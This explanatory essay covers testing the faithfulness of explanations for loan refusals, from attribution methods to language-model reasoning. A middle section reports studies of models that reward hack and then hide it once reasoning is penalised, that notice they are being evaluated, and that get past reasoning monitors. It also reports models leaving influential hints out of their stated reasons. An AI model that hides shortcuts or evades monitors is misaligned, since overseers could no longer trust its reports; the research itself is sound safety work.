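Suppose a language model decides the lender's applications and has picked up the same rule as the small credit model. A tester submits an application showing no regular income and no default, first with an address outside area Z and then with one inside. The model approves the first and refuses the second. If its stated reason for the refusal is "no regular income", it leaves out the address, which changed the decision, since the approved application showed no regular income either.

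Running this test on the refused applicant's own file would reveal nothing. She has a default, so the model would refuse her at either address, and there would be no change in the decision for its reasons to explain. When a language model gives only a yes or no decision, the test therefore needs files close to the pass mark.

The test must also be repeated, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. A tester can submit each version 20 times, for example, and compare the refusal rates. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests commercial models on medical questions, counts separately how often answers change, how often they match the hint and how often the explanation mentions it. It plants hints towards both right and wrong answers. Using both kinds is worth copying, since a postcode may help to predict repayment. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers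 in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### When training penalises the reasoning text

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative by penalising what it contains. Futurism's *Preeminent Prevaricators* describes an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4o to check another model's reasoning for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. The model being checked often stated the shortcut openly in its reasoning ("Let's hack"). When the researchers penalised such passages, it kept taking shortcuts but stopped mentioning them in its reasoning.

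Google later produced the same pattern by accident, which it disclosed in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts had reached the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

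In a comparable run without the reasoning exposed in this way, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them, though the evidence comes from one small run. A lender could easily repeat the mistake. If its compliance staff mark down every reasoning text that mentions a postcode, and the lender trains its model on those marks, the texts may stop mentioning postcodes while the decisions still depend on them. The lender should instead test whether decisions change when only the postcode changes, and penalise the model when they do.

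### Whether an omission is a false account

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the planted-hint test does not distinguish between two faults. A reasoning text may misreport how the model reached its answer, or it may report part of the process correctly and leave out the rest, as any explanation simpler than the model does.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the texts that had not mentioned the hint. One test replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. Another test made the model unlearn a single reasoning step.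 For one of the three models, at least half of the texts that the researchers could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 reasoning texts for each question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or a hidden label, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. So some omissions seem to depend on which text is sampled, but there are other influences that the models almost never mention.

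Their distinction is sound, but it does little to help the refused applicant. Her letter about the default contains nothing false, but it is incomplete, and United States credit law requires every principal reason. She also receives only one letter, not 16. The provider can make better use of the result, because it can generate the reasoning many times and test any feature that appears even once.

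### Whether everyone gets equally good reasons

People benefit less from a right to reasons if the reasons they receive are worse. In Veldanda's study, five language models explained decisions on hiring, medical priority, credit and legal risk. Each pair of prompts differed only in a detail such as a name suggesting a different sex, race or religion. The decision was the same within each pair, so any difference in the output was in the explanation.

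Explanations within a pair differed in length by an average of 30 words, with a median of 13.5. Qwen3 32B had the largest gaps, averaging 74 words, and sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. The average gap for Llama 3.3 70B was 12.6 words.

Veldanda reports that all eight measures of difference were highly significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the study tested whether the absolute size of the difference was above zero. Any change of name can alter a few words, so two names from the same group might also have produced a significant result. The study has no such pairs for comparison.

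The results that show which group received longer explanations are more informative and more modest. Explanations for Muslim applicants were shorter than those for Christian applicants in 65% of pairs, by 14 words on average, and made about 1.5 fewer distinct points, but this comparison covered only eight scenarios. Women received explanations 17 words longer than men's. Applicants from racial minorities received shorter explanations than white applicants in 55% of pairs, close to an even split.

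Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every case in equal detail, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone in the two models with the largest gaps. A lender that uses a language model only for the wording can instead leave out the applicant's name and add it to the letter afterwards, since the model doesn't need the name to explain a deduction.

### Checking a letter against the rules

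Veldanda did not measure whether the explanations were correct, because that requires knowing the criteria behind the decision. Arunkumar used known criteria, writing programs for seven sets of rules, including the United States rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. He gave 20 language models the rules, a request and the decision, and they wrote 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program compared them with the exact reasons for the refusal. Each reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, like an exact anchor.

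The models were given the rules, and 74% to 97% of their explanations, depending on the model, named a reason that had really applied. The more common problem was that explanations left out other reasons that also applied. One family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets and the regulation but didn't mention the home.

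The refused loan applicant is in the same position. One reason is the default, and the other is the lack of a regular income in area Z. The table applies his kinds of check to four possible letters.

| Facts the letter cites | Names a full reason? | Cited facts that belong to a reason | Reasons covered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Default, no regular income | Yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
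| Default, short credit history | Yes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Default, no regular income in area Z | Yes | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

All four letters pass the check for a true reason. Counting the cited facts that belong to a reason catches the invented credit history but not the missing postcode. Only the last column separates the complete letter from the others. The same weakness affects a language model used as a checker. In Arunkumar's study, such checkers approved nearly every explanation when he asked them whether its reasons were correct. (Whether acting on the reasons would help the person is a separate question, and his strongest checker did much better on it.)

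Arunkumar concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should come from the decision function itself. This is easy for the small credit model, because the program that computes the score can record "default: −20" and "area Z without regular income: −30". The language model can put both lines into plain English, and a second program confirms that the letter contains both deductions and no others. With a model of several hundred trees, the lender would have to use a calculated attribution as the record. The letter could then match the record and still leave out the postcode because of the baseline the lender chose.

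### What written reasoning is good evidence for

Unreliable reasoning can still contain useful information. Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that reasoning can help people detect bad behaviour without exactly matching the model's computation. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google calls reading its models' reasoning one of its most effective monitoring techniques, and avoids training directly against its monitors to keep it effective.

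If the reasoning text for a refused applicant includes "the address is in a high-risk area", an investigator has good grounds to test the postcode, but a text that doesn't mention the address shows very little about whether it affected the decision. At Young's average rate, about 300 of every 1,000 decisions that an influence had changed would come with reasoning that doesn't acknowledge it.

Written reasoning can also show that a test is unrepresentative. Exame reports on an OpenAI study of six models whose reasoning included remarks that they suspected they were being evaluated. Such remarks appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of OpenAI's coding tool. A tester who finds them in a model's reasoning about trial loan applications should be slow to assume that the model treats real applicants the same way.

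Reading a model's reasoning can also make checking less accurate. Exame describes a simulation in which Britain's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of another model's actions. Astra missed 19% when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records there were or why Astra missed more with the reasoning, and in other experiments the reasoning helped. A cautious reviewer of a refusal could compare decisions on similar files before reading the stated reasons.

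Written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often get past monitors of its reasoning, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. Deciding a loan from three facts is easy, so a model needs to write down almost nothing to do it. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI research on models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer ones increasingly solve complex problems, too, without writing out the intermediate steps.

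## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The lender's letter about the default passes one standard test of faithfulness and fails another. A default alone is enough for a refusal, so the stated reason supports the decision. But the letter leaves out the refused applicant's postcode, and changing only the postcode raises her score more than clearing only the default does. A tester can find this with a few altered copies of her file.

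The tester needs query access, which is the ability to submit altered applications and see the resulting scores. Someone who also has the model's weights and training data can run further tests, but these mostly examine the method behind the explanation and are less useful for checking one person's letter.

### Recomputing the explanation

The tester first repeats the lender's calculation. This requires knowing the method, the output it explained (score or decision), the baseline, how the lender grouped the features and how many samples the lender used. If the results differ, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, recommends checking first that both calculations explain the same output and use the same features. The tester then compares the baselines and the treatment of missing features, and estimates the sampling error by running each calculation with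 many more samples. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

Suppose the lender attributes 20 points to the default, 30 to income and 0 to area, and the tester gets 20, 15 and 15. Both sets of figures are correct, because the lender used a baseline from inside area Z and the tester used one from outside. If the tester recomputes with the lender's baseline, this can expose a wrong or invented figure, but not that the baseline was a convenient choice. Checking the totals won't expose that either, since both sets add up to 50.

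It is more useful to turn each statement into a prediction and test it by querying the model. "The default took off 20 points" implies that her score will rise from 10 to 30 if the tester clears the default and changes nothing else, and it does. "Area took off no points" implies that her score will stay at 10 if only her address changes, but it rises to 40.

### Resetting the features that the explanation names

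This way of checking is called a deletion test, and its result is known as comprehensiveness. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that classify text, introduced the measure for explanations that pick out words. In symbols,

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

where R is the set of features the explanation names and s measures how strongly the model supports the decision. For a refusal, s can be the number of points the applicant lost. A table has no words to delete, so the tester resets each feature to a reference value instead. With a regular income, no default and an address outside area Z as the reference, the results are:

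| Feature reset | New score | Points regained |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 20 |
| Income | 40 | 30 |
| Area | 40 | 30 |

The test detects the error in the attribution that gave area 0. It also shows that the split of 20, 15 and 15 should not be read as evidence that the default mattered most. The split is a correct Shapley calculation, and the points regained are not a better way to divide the loss. They add up to 80, although she lost only 50, because they count the deduction for income and area twice.

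The tester must choose the reference independently of the lender. If the tester used the lender's baseline, which comes from inside area Z, resetting her area would leave it unchanged, and the attribution of 0 would pass the test.

Testing the decision would also miss the problem, because she is still refused after each of the three resets. As in the test on a language model, a tester who can see only decisions needs a file close to the pass mark, and should clear the default before comparing addresses.

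Resetting one feature at a time can completely miss a feature's effect. Shanklin and colleagues point to penalties that apply if either of two factors is adverse. Suppose the lender deducted 30 points from anyone who has no regular income or lives in area Z. The applicant would still score 10, and resetting either feature alone would not change her score, because the other would still trigger the penalty. Resetting both would raise it to 40. The tester therefore has to try pairs as well, which is easy with three features but means testing 4,950 pairs with 100.

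An explanation can also predict the size of an effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 features inside a model and compared the effects with SHAP's predictions. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP's figures correlated at 0.26 with how much each feature mattered, but at −0.05 with whether it pushed the output up or down, which is no better than chance. A refusal letter lists what counted against someone, so anyone testing it should record whether the score rose or fell, as well as by how much.

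A deletion test favours explanations made by deleting features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared feature ablation, SHAP and LIME on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and reports the change in the output. On a test that also replaces features, where 1 is a perfect score, ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99, depending on how accurate the models were. SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50. The researchers suspect that ablation did so well because it uses the same logic as the test. On a second test, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods scored almost the same.

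### Keeping only the features that the explanation names

The sufficiency test, which also comes from *ERASER*, works the other way round. The tester keeps the named features and resets the rest:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A low result is good because it means the named features account for most of the output. If the tester keeps the refused applicant's default and resets her income and area, the applicant scores 40 and the lender still refuses her. If the tester judges the short letter by the decision, it passes even though it omits the postcode.

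A tester can see from the score how much the letter leaves out. The default accounts for 20 of the 50 points she lost, so the letter leaves the other 30, more than half the loss, unexplained. This is a good reason to ask for scores even when the applicant received only a yes or no.

A sufficiency test does not detect other reasons that would have been enough by themselves. To look for them, the tester can reset the named feature and keep everything else the same. For example, if a lender says it refused an applicant because of a default, but would still refuse her without it, there must be another reason.

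Sufficiency is also no guide to fairness. When El Kacemi and colleagues tried to reduce stereotyping in their model of human-rights judgments, sufficiency was the measure that worsened, and fairness did not improve. Sufficiency also worsened when they shuffled the word pairs their method relied on, so the worsening had nothing to do with stereotypes.

### Small changes to the application

A stability test checks whether similar applications get similar explanations. One common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in an explanation φ within a small distance r of the applicant:

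Max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each case and measured how much the explanations changed. LIME's explanations generally changed least, averaging 0.12 to 0.45 compared with 0.89 to 1.46 for SHAP, even though LIME was the least faithful of the three methods on the replacement test. Stable explanations need not be faithful. For example, a lender that sent everyone the same sentence about a default would have perfectly stable explanations, whatever the reasons for its decisions.

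A method with low average sensitivity can also be very unstable in individual cases. For one group of models and cases, ablation had an average sensitivity of only 0.27, but the largest single change was 72.6. The person who received that explanation might have got a completely different one after a trivial correction to their file.

An explanation can be unstable and still be faithful. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that stability tests treat two inputs as similar because their numbers are close, although the model may treat them very differently. In the small credit model, someone who differs from the refused applicant only in having a regular income loses nothing for living in area Z, so her explanation ought to be different. A stability test is therefore more informative if the tester first checks that the model behaves the same way on both files. The simplest test is to explain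 the same file several times, since any change must then come from the explanation method.

### Randomising the model

People with access to the model can check whether the explanation depends on it at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on.

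In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of the original network. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned.

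Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to each pixel, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that traces only positive signals back to the pixels, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no model. People had found these maps convincing because a bird's outline looks like a sensible reason to answer "bird".

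Later work makes a failed test harder to interpret:

- Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps never resemble each other. They also found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and watched the output. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure.
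- *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task.
- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the tester randomises the weights.

The ranking of the methods therefore means little, but the basic idea of randomisation is still useful for catching an explanation that ignores the model. The survey lists no randomisation results for LIME or the usual versions of SHAP, which lenders are more likely to use than saliency maps, so a lender would have to run the test itself.

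With a small model, the tester can change a single weight by hand. If the tester sets the deduction for a default to zero, the refused applicant scores 30, and the only possible reason for refusing her is that she lives in area Z without a regular income. A language model that writes the letter without seeing the deductions would fail this test, because changing the credit model would not change its letter.

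### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that a model in a deletion test may give a strange answer simply because it has never seen anything like the altered input. They blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each image of a large collection. A network trained on intact images classified only 0.5% of the blanked images correctly. When they trained new networks on the blanked images, accuracy was 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for intact ones. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

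Their alternative is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest from all the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. They first tried this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried any information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

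On real images, three widely used methods did no better than a random ranking. Two others, which combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

This test has its own bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the explanations before running it. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring seems to help because the test then removes whole patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. The pattern of removal mattered even when it was chosen without using the model. On one set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were missing at random, but only 28% when the missing half was one random rectangle.

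Credit files contain duplicate information. Suppose again that the lender records each applicant's nearest branch, which matches area Z perfectly. If the tester removes the area and retrains, the new model can learn the same rule from the branch. Accuracy stays the same, so area looks unimportant, even though the original model took 30 points off the applicant's score because of it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide one another's importance and that the retrained model is a different model. Retraining can help a lender choose an explanation method, but it is poor evidence of whether a letter correctly explains the old model's decision.

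### Planting a known cause

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A tester can avoid this problem by building a model whose reasons are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version of this test for text by Bastings and colleagues. They add an artificial clue to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. Confirming that the model uses the clue is essential, because a faithful explanation should leave out a clue the model never learned to use.

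*AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out, shows how to set the pass marks. Its developers planted known weights for seven criteria in an artificial population. Before training, they decided that the recovered ranking had to correlate with the planted one at 0.85 or more and that the top three criteria had to be identical. The paper also warns that "eight out of eight" refers only to the checks the developers had coded, not to every conclusion in their specification.

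A lender can test its usual explanation software on the small credit model before sending any real letters, since the model's formula is known. It runs the software on the refused applicant's file and checks whether income and area both appear in the explanation. SHAP with a baseline from inside area Z fails this test, and so does an anchor search that stops at the default.

The planted cause has to resemble the fault the tester is worried about. A method that finds a simple deduction for defaults may miss one that depends on a combination of two features. Success on an artificial model also doesn't guarantee success on the real one, which may use features in ways nobody thought of planting.

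### Altered files that resemble no real person

The finding about blanked images leads to the main technical objection to query tests. Age, years with the bank and account balance tend to rise together. If a tester changes a 60-year-old customer's age to 20 but leaves her 35 years with the bank, the file describes a customer who could not exist. The model was not trained on such cases, so a jump in the score may reflect extrapolation rather than how the model treats real customers.

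Researchers disagree about how to answer this objection. Janzing and colleagues, whom the survey cites, accept the odd files and hold that forcing a feature to a new value is the right way to find out what the model does with it. The model is a function, and it gives that score to that file whether or not such a customer exists. For risk management, Aas and colleagues would instead fill in only values that fit the rest of the file. This keeps the files realistic, but a second model has to decide what is realistic, and someone then has to check that model too. This approach can also credit a feature that the first model never uses, as happened with the nearest branch in the SHAP calculation.

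Another answer is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation must predict the effect of each alteration within a stated tolerance, and the alterations must be valid. If the tester masks parts of the input, they are valid only if the model was also trained on masked inputs. A lender could meet this condition by training its model on files with some fields marked "unknown" and using the same mark in its tests. It would have to plan this before building the model, so this doesn't help with a refusal it has already sent.

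The first view seems right for a refusal letter if the question is which inputs the formula used, since the lender applied that formula to the applicant. It gives weaker evidence about how the model treats people in general. A practical compromise is to copy reference values from real applicants and reset closely linked features together. If a model used both the postcode and the nearest branch, changing only the postcode might barely affect the score, and changing both would show their joint effect. The small credit model doesn't have this problem, because all eight combinations describe possible people.

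### When the tests disagree

The two tests from *ERASER* rank possible letters to the refused applicant in opposite orders. In this table, higher numbers are better in the middle column and lower numbers are better in the last.

| Features the letter names | Points regained when reset (comprehensiveness) | Lost points left unexplained (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 20 | 30 |
| Area | 30 | 50 |
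| Default and area | 50 | 30 |
| Income and area | 30 | 20 |
| All three | 50 | 0 |

If the letter can name only one feature, naming the area scores best on comprehensiveness and naming the default scores best on sufficiency. Only a letter that names all three features scores best on both.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts can arise between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third test, infidelity. Infidelity compares the change that an attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

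Infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

A low value is good. The proof uses a model with four yes/no features and three attributions for the same output. Each test ranks a different attribution as the most faithful, so any two tests order at least one pair of attributions differently.

Infidelity can even rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which resets the tester uses. For the refused applicant, the attribution of 20, 30 and 30 exactly predicts the effect of resetting any one feature, so its infidelity is 0, while 20, 15 and 15 gets 150. If the tester resets every combination of features, the first attribution gets 257 and the second only 129, because the first counts the joint deduction twice whenever income and area are both reset.

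Shanklin and colleagues think the two tests give different results because the explanation is ambiguous, rather than because of measurement error that better tests would eventually remove. A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but a list of features leaves unclear what it is supposed to be accurate about. "Default" might mean that the decision depended on the default, or that the default was enough for it. In the example the second statement is true and the first is false, so the tests correctly give different results. The remedy is to decide what the explanation has to establish and then pick the test.

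Shanklin and colleagues base the choice of reference customer on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Their worked example is a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for United States credit notices. It uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference customer, and reports the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be close to the pass mark, since the notice explains why the applicant fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their own illustration uses a customer with favourable values on every feature.

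How to rank joint effects is harder to settle. In one example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 units of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting either factor in the combination would remove all 4 units, more than correcting late payments or enquiries would. If the lender had recorded this applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking the law requires. The aim of helping people find errors is a reason not to split the joint effect. It applies to the refused applicant too, whose postcode ranks below the default because a joint effect is split.

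The table shows how a test might be chosen for her letter. The first two rows are a matter of judgement, because neither the European nor the United States rules specify a test.

| Purpose of the explanation | Suitable test | Result for "You have a recorded default" |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the principal reasons under United States credit law | Reset features singly and in pairs, with a reference near the pass mark | Fails: omits the largest deduction |
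| Describing the procedure actually applied under the GDPR | Predict the score after every combination of resets | Fails: gives no figures and omits two features |
| Telling her whether a default alone leads to refusal | Sufficiency, on the decision | Passes |
| Investigating possible redlining | Change only the address, with and without the default | Fails: the address changes the score both times |

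### A test report for the refused applicant

A reviewer can copy the following report and replace the details.

The applicant scored 10, below the pass mark of 50, and was refused. The letter gives one reason: "You have a recorded default."

**Access.** The reviewer submitted altered files and received scores. The lender did not disclose its formula.

The reference file describes an applicant with a regular income, no default and an address outside area Z, and it scores 60. The reviewer chose this file, and all the altered files describe applicants who could exist.

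The pass condition, fixed before the test, is that resetting each feature the letter names must raise the score more than resetting any feature it omits.

| Query | Score | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Original file, submitted three times | 10, 10, 10 | The score is reproducible |
| Reset default | 30 | The stated reason is true and cost 20 points |
| Reset income | 40 | Omitted from the letter; 30 points |
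| Reset area | 40 | Omitted from the letter; 30 points |
| Reset income and area, keeping the default | 40 | Income and area share one deduction of 30; the default alone is enough for refusal |
| Reset default and area | 60 | Approval, although she still has no regular income |

**Not tested.** Whether the applicant's records are correct, and whether past repayments justify the deduction for area Z.

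**Result.** Fail. The letter is true but accounts for only 20 of the 50 points lost.

A correction has been requested. "You lost 30 points because you live in area Z and have no regular income, and 20 points because you have a recorded default."

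## What one explanation can establish about a complex model

An explanation that passes its tests is true of the model that made the decision. It may be just as true of other models that treat people quite differently. Suppose a second lender has the same pass mark of 50 but uses the formula

Score = 60 − 20·D − 30·(1 − I)

This lender takes 30 points off everyone without a regular income and does not use the address at all. The refused applicant again scores 60 − 20 − 30 = 10. Either lender could truthfully tell her all of the following:

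- We refuse anyone with a recorded default.
- With a regular income and no default, you would have scored 60 and got the loan.
- Compared with a successful applicant from your own area, you lost 20 points for the default, 30 for income and none for area.

Even with all three statements, she could not work out which formula the lender used. The two formulas give different scores only to people outside area Z who have no regular income, and lead to different decisions only if those people also have no default. People in this last group score 60 and get the loan under the first formula, but score 30 and are refused under the second.

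Other explanations would distinguish the two lenders. If the applicant cleared her default and moved out of area Z, the first lender would approve her and the second would not. An attribution with a baseline from outside area Z would also distinguish them, giving 20, 15 and 15 for the first formula and 20, 30 and 0 for the second. But 20, 15 and 15 would also be correct for a third formula, 60 − 20·D − 15·(1 − I) − 15·Z. A lender using that formula would refuse people in area Z who have a regular income and no default, whereas the first lender approves them.

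### Counting the rules that remain possible

Günther and colleagues developed a general way to measure how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with a class of functions that represents what the recipient already knows, such as "the model is a decision tree with at most three levels of questions". Two smaller sets follow:

- F_predict contains the functions in the class that give this applicant the same output as the real model.
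- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct.

With eight kinds of applicant and a yes/no decision, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for who gets a loan. Knowing that the applicant was refused leaves 128. The statement about defaults determines the decision for three more kinds of applicant, which leaves 16. The income counterfactual determines it for one more, which leaves eight, including both lenders' rules.

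Counting fails when a feature such as income can take endlessly many values, because infinitely many functions then remain. Günther and colleagues therefore use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Pick n people at random and toss a coin for each one to label them "approve" or "refuse". Then find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels. A class that can match any labels has a high complexity, while a single fixed function agrees with half of them on average and has a complexity of zero. In symbols,

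Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of person i and f(xᵢ) is the function's decision, with +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The average runs over samples and coin tosses. An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) is smaller than Rₙ(F_predict).

If n is 1 and all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, the complexity is the share of kinds whose decision is still open. It is 7/8 after the refusal, 4/8 after the statement about defaults and 3/8 after the income counterfactual. Both explanations are therefore informative, but they do not show whether the lender uses the address. Günther and colleagues accept that their measure does not identify what the recipient has learned and treat informativeness as a minimum requirement.

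Some faithful explanations do not meet even this requirement. "We refused you because you scored 10" is accurate, but it rules out nothing beyond what the score already ruled out.

### Where common explanations stop being informative

The small credit model is an easy case because one record in eight is a large share of all possible records. If features vary continuously, a random sample has practically no chance of including the exact record an explanation refers to. A flexible enough model can then be consistent with the explanation and still produce any set of decisions for the people in the sample. The table gives the main results, some of which hold only for a large enough sample.

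| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's slope at the applicant's record) | Any differentiable function | The slopes are limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor that allows exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
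| Anchor without exceptions | – | The rule covers a real share of people, whatever the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | Even for trees of any depth and all continuous functions |

The proof for ordinary counterfactuals is short. However the coin tosses land, a tree of unlimited depth can match them for any finite sample of people. To agree with the counterfactual too, it needs one more leaf (an end point of the tree) that approves the record in question. A tree with at most K levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so using one for the counterfactual means one fewer for everyone else, and the complexity falls. The drop may be small, since a tree with ten levels has up to 1,024 leaves.

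An anchor with 95% precision fails for a similar reason. The tree can put the contrary decisions for a whole sample into leaves small enough to stay within the permitted 5%. An anchor without exceptions rules this out. The closest counterfactual is informative because it guarantees that every record nearer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant.

SHAP uses much more of the data, so its failure is less obvious. The SHAP values depend on the model's average output and its output for records that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can fit everyone in the sample with leaves too small to contain any record that shares a value with the applicant, and still produce the required SHAP values through its outputs elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove the same for sums of separate one-feature functions, provided each function can be a tree of any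 depth. This is surprising because SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution in such models.

If a model's output follows a straight line with tiny, steep wiggles, its gradient at one point shows the direction of the wiggle but not of the line. LIME can have the same problem when it gives weight only to records very close to the applicant.

A single explanation can settle a question about a hidden model if the auditor knows what type of model it is. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature, such as a postcode. If the model is linear and its features are continuous, the closest counterfactual changes every feature the model uses and no others, so one query is enough. Without explanations, the auditor could test random pairs of records that differ only in the feature in question, but would need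 many pairs if few of them get different decisions.

This relies on the provider telling the truth and on the auditor being right about the type of model. An auditor who mistook the first lender's formula for a linear one might see that the income counterfactual leaves the address unchanged and wrongly conclude that the address does not affect the decision.

People can expose a false claim about the type of model by comparing their explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a rule that combines gender and an income threshold in a way that no linear model can reproduce, so explanations of the rule would contradict a provider's claim to use a linear model. If the first lender claimed to deduct separate points for income and area, four applicants without defaults could disprove it. Three of them score 60 and the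 fourth, who has no regular income and lives in area Z, scores 30, which separate deductions cannot produce.

### Attributions and the effect of a change

People who receive an attribution often want to know what would happen if one fact about them changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for rich classes of models SHAP cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. Their theorem covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its baseline output, and which, when features do not interact, gives each feature the same attribution it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along the path from the baseline to the applicant.

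Suppose a lender's model scores people only on income. An applicant who earns £20,000 scores 10, and the reference customer, who earns £40,000, scores 60. Income is the only feature, so its attribution must be the whole difference, −50. That attribution would be the same whether an income of £21,000 raised her score to 12 or lowered it to 8, so it doesn't show whether earning slightly more would help her.

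The general proof constructs such pairs of models for any number of features. Choose any attribution for a feature, and any way for the output to respond to that feature near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that some model has both. They build it by adjusting the output further away, where this changes the comparison with the baseline but not the applicant's surroundings. One model's score may therefore rise with income while another's falls, even though income has the same attribution in both. Anyone who sees only the attribution has to treat the two models alike, so

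specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same rate for the second kind. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and no method of reading the attribution can do better on one without doing worse on the other.

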